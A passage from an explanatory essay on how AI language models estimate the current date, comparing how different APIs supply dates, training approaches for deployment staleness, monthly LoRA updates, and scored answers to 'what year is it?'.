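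Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from that revision in which someone is comparing job offers. The model may rely on a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. The same approach would work well for a model's assumption about the current year.

### When the programmer leaves out the date

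Suppose a programmer sends a model a single question and forgets to include the date. What the model receives depends on the developer.

| How the programmer runs the model | Date the model receives |
|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's programming interface | None |
| Recent GPT models through OpenAI's interface | The current date, added by OpenAI |
| Llama 3.1 with its standard template | 26 July 2024 |
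| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Whatever the surrounding software fills in |

In the first case, the model has to rely on its default year or an estimate. The Llama template is worse in one respect, because a model has good reason to trust a date in its prompt and this one is more than two years old. The template also gives a cutoff of December 2023, so the model would calculate that its training data is about seven months old, no matter how long people had been using it.

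The gpt-oss models use a message format called Harmony. *Let's Call It Day-That-Ends-In-Y Engineering* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes the current date and the knowledge cutoff as required fields in that format. Requiring the date makes it harder to forget but can't ensure that it is right, since anyone can run the weights with software that fills in an old date.

OpenAI advises programmers to use tools to give models information about events after their training cutoff. This is good advice for facts, but a line of text from the computer's clock is a simpler way to provide the date. The model can also use the date to decide when a search is worthwhile.

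### Describing long use in training

A developer could prepare a model for conversations that don't give the current date by training it on a document about what deployment is like. The document would explain that people will use the model for months or years after its training data ends, so recent news will seem strange to it. It could also give figures, such as a typical gap of six months between the end of the data and release, followed by 18 months of use, and explain that an unfamiliar product is not evidence that the model is being tested.

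Anthropic already trains Claude on its constitution, which it wrote mainly for Claude. The company lists limited knowledge of a model's deployment context as one cause of bad behavior, and the constitution includes information the company thinks Claude needs to make good choices. Facts about the staleness gap would fit that purpose.

The constitution also contains an argument against handling dates with a rigid rule. Anthropic worries that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, could learn that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself first. Training a model to warn about its cutoff in every answer might have the same effect. Anthropic accepts that strict rules make sense where mistakes are very serious, but mistakes on most questions about the date aren't.

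A document alone might not change what a model does. OLMo2 learned in pre-training where its data ended, but it didn't settle on a year when asked until it was fine-tuned on example conversations. A document could similarly teach a model to describe the staleness gap without teaching it to allow for that gap when it writes a search query.

The 2026 experiments on example conversations did test dates, and they give more reason for confidence. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year a small model stated by shifting the years in its examples. Google DeepMind prevented date confusion in Gemini 3 Flash by replacing several hundred example answers. Neither experiment used a document about the model's situation, so they can't show how much one would add. The results suggest that a developer should pair such a document with a few hundred conversations in which the model handles late dates, unfamiliar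 news and missing dates sensibly.

Those conversations should vary the date. If every example takes place a year after the cutoff, the model may just learn a default year one later than the old one. The examples should also include old facts that remain true, or the model could learn to doubt everything it knows. That risk may be greater in large models, given how broadly GPT-4.1 generalized from archaic bird names.

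### A new small update every month

A more ambitious idea is to make several versions of this training, each for a different length of time after the cutoff, and to switch to the next version every month. The developer wouldn't need to retrain the whole model. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

W is a large table of weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables whose product, the correction, has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

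The developer could prepare all 18 corrections for an 18-month service period before release, because they depend on elapsed time, not on the news. The model's weights would differ between February 2026 and February 2027, so it could give different answers to the same question. If the switches happened on time, its remaining uncertainty about the date would have a standard deviation of about nine days, compared with about five months for the elapsed time in the worked example.

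However, the monthly correction would still rely on the developer's calendar, as a timestamp does. A timestamp gives the exact day and adds almost no overhead, so the correction is worth considering mainly for habits that a timestamp doesn't change, such as a model's verb tenses. The evidence on tenses is discouraging, since year-shifted fine-tuning changed the year OLMo2-1B stated but muddled its tenses. Editing the weights directly did shift the tenses, so a correction built that way might do better.

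Monthly changes would also require the developer to test every version. Programmers who rely on a model behaving the same way each time would object, as they did when OpenAI added a changing date. People who run the weights themselves could forget to switch versions, leaving their model with an outdated date that no one could see or correct in the prompt.

### Three answers to "what year is it?"

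Suppose a user asks the model from the worked example what year it is, and nothing in the context indicates the date. The model's training data seem to end in June 2025, and it should put 65% on 2026 and 35% on 2027. It could give the year its training data end, decline to answer, or give its best estimate and say how sure it is.

The table compares them using the logarithmic score. A refusal contains no probabilities, so the table treats it as a 10% probability on each of ten years. The first row assumes a model that puts 90% on 2025, 9% on 2026 and 1% on 2027.

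| Answer | Chance that the named year is right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 2025" | 0% | −3.18 |
| "I can't know" | No year named | −2.30 |
| "Probably 2026, possibly 2027" | 65% for 2026 | −0.65 |

The best argument for answering 2025 is that it keeps the date consistent with the model's other facts. If a user asks how long a country's prime minister has been in office, a model that assumes it is 2025 will give a figure that was correct in 2025. A model that changes the date to 2026 but keeps the same prime minister adds a year to the term of someone who may have left. The training year is also the same every time, and an attentive user can tell from it that the model is out of date. But 2025 is never the right answer in this example, and the model can get the same consistency by dating its facts, as in "as of June 2025, she had been in office for three years".

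The case for refusing is stronger than its score suggests. Almost every user who asks has a phone or computer that shows the date, so a correct guess is worth little to them, while a wrong year in a contract could cause real trouble. If the model had to name one year without qualification, answering 2026 would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less than about 1.9 times (0.65/0.35) as much harm as a correct answer did good. Refusing also gives the user a reason to supply the date.

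Refusing to name the year changes only what the model tells the user. The model still needs a year to calculate an age or search for the newest version of a program, and it may default to 2025 without anyone noticing. "I can't know" is also a little misleading, because the model has good reason to rule out most years.

The best estimate uses those grounds, and a user can see the assumption and correct it. But the estimate depends on what the model assumes about its own release. If the lag was eighteen months instead of six, the same split falls a year later, with 65% for 2027 and 35% for 2028, and a model that had ruled out 2028 would score minus infinity on about a third of the questions. The model should therefore keep a few percent for later years. A program may also drop the qualification and keep only "2026", which turns a well-calibrated answer into one that is wrong 35% of the time.

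In conversation, the model should give its best estimate by default, preferably explaining briefly that it can't see the date and offering to use the correct one. If the year will go into something hard to undo, the model should ask for the date. If a program needs the year, the programmer should take it from the computer's clock. Goldsmith did much the same after a model kept putting the wrong weekdays in automated reports. Ordinary code now writes the dates, and the model writes the sentences around them.
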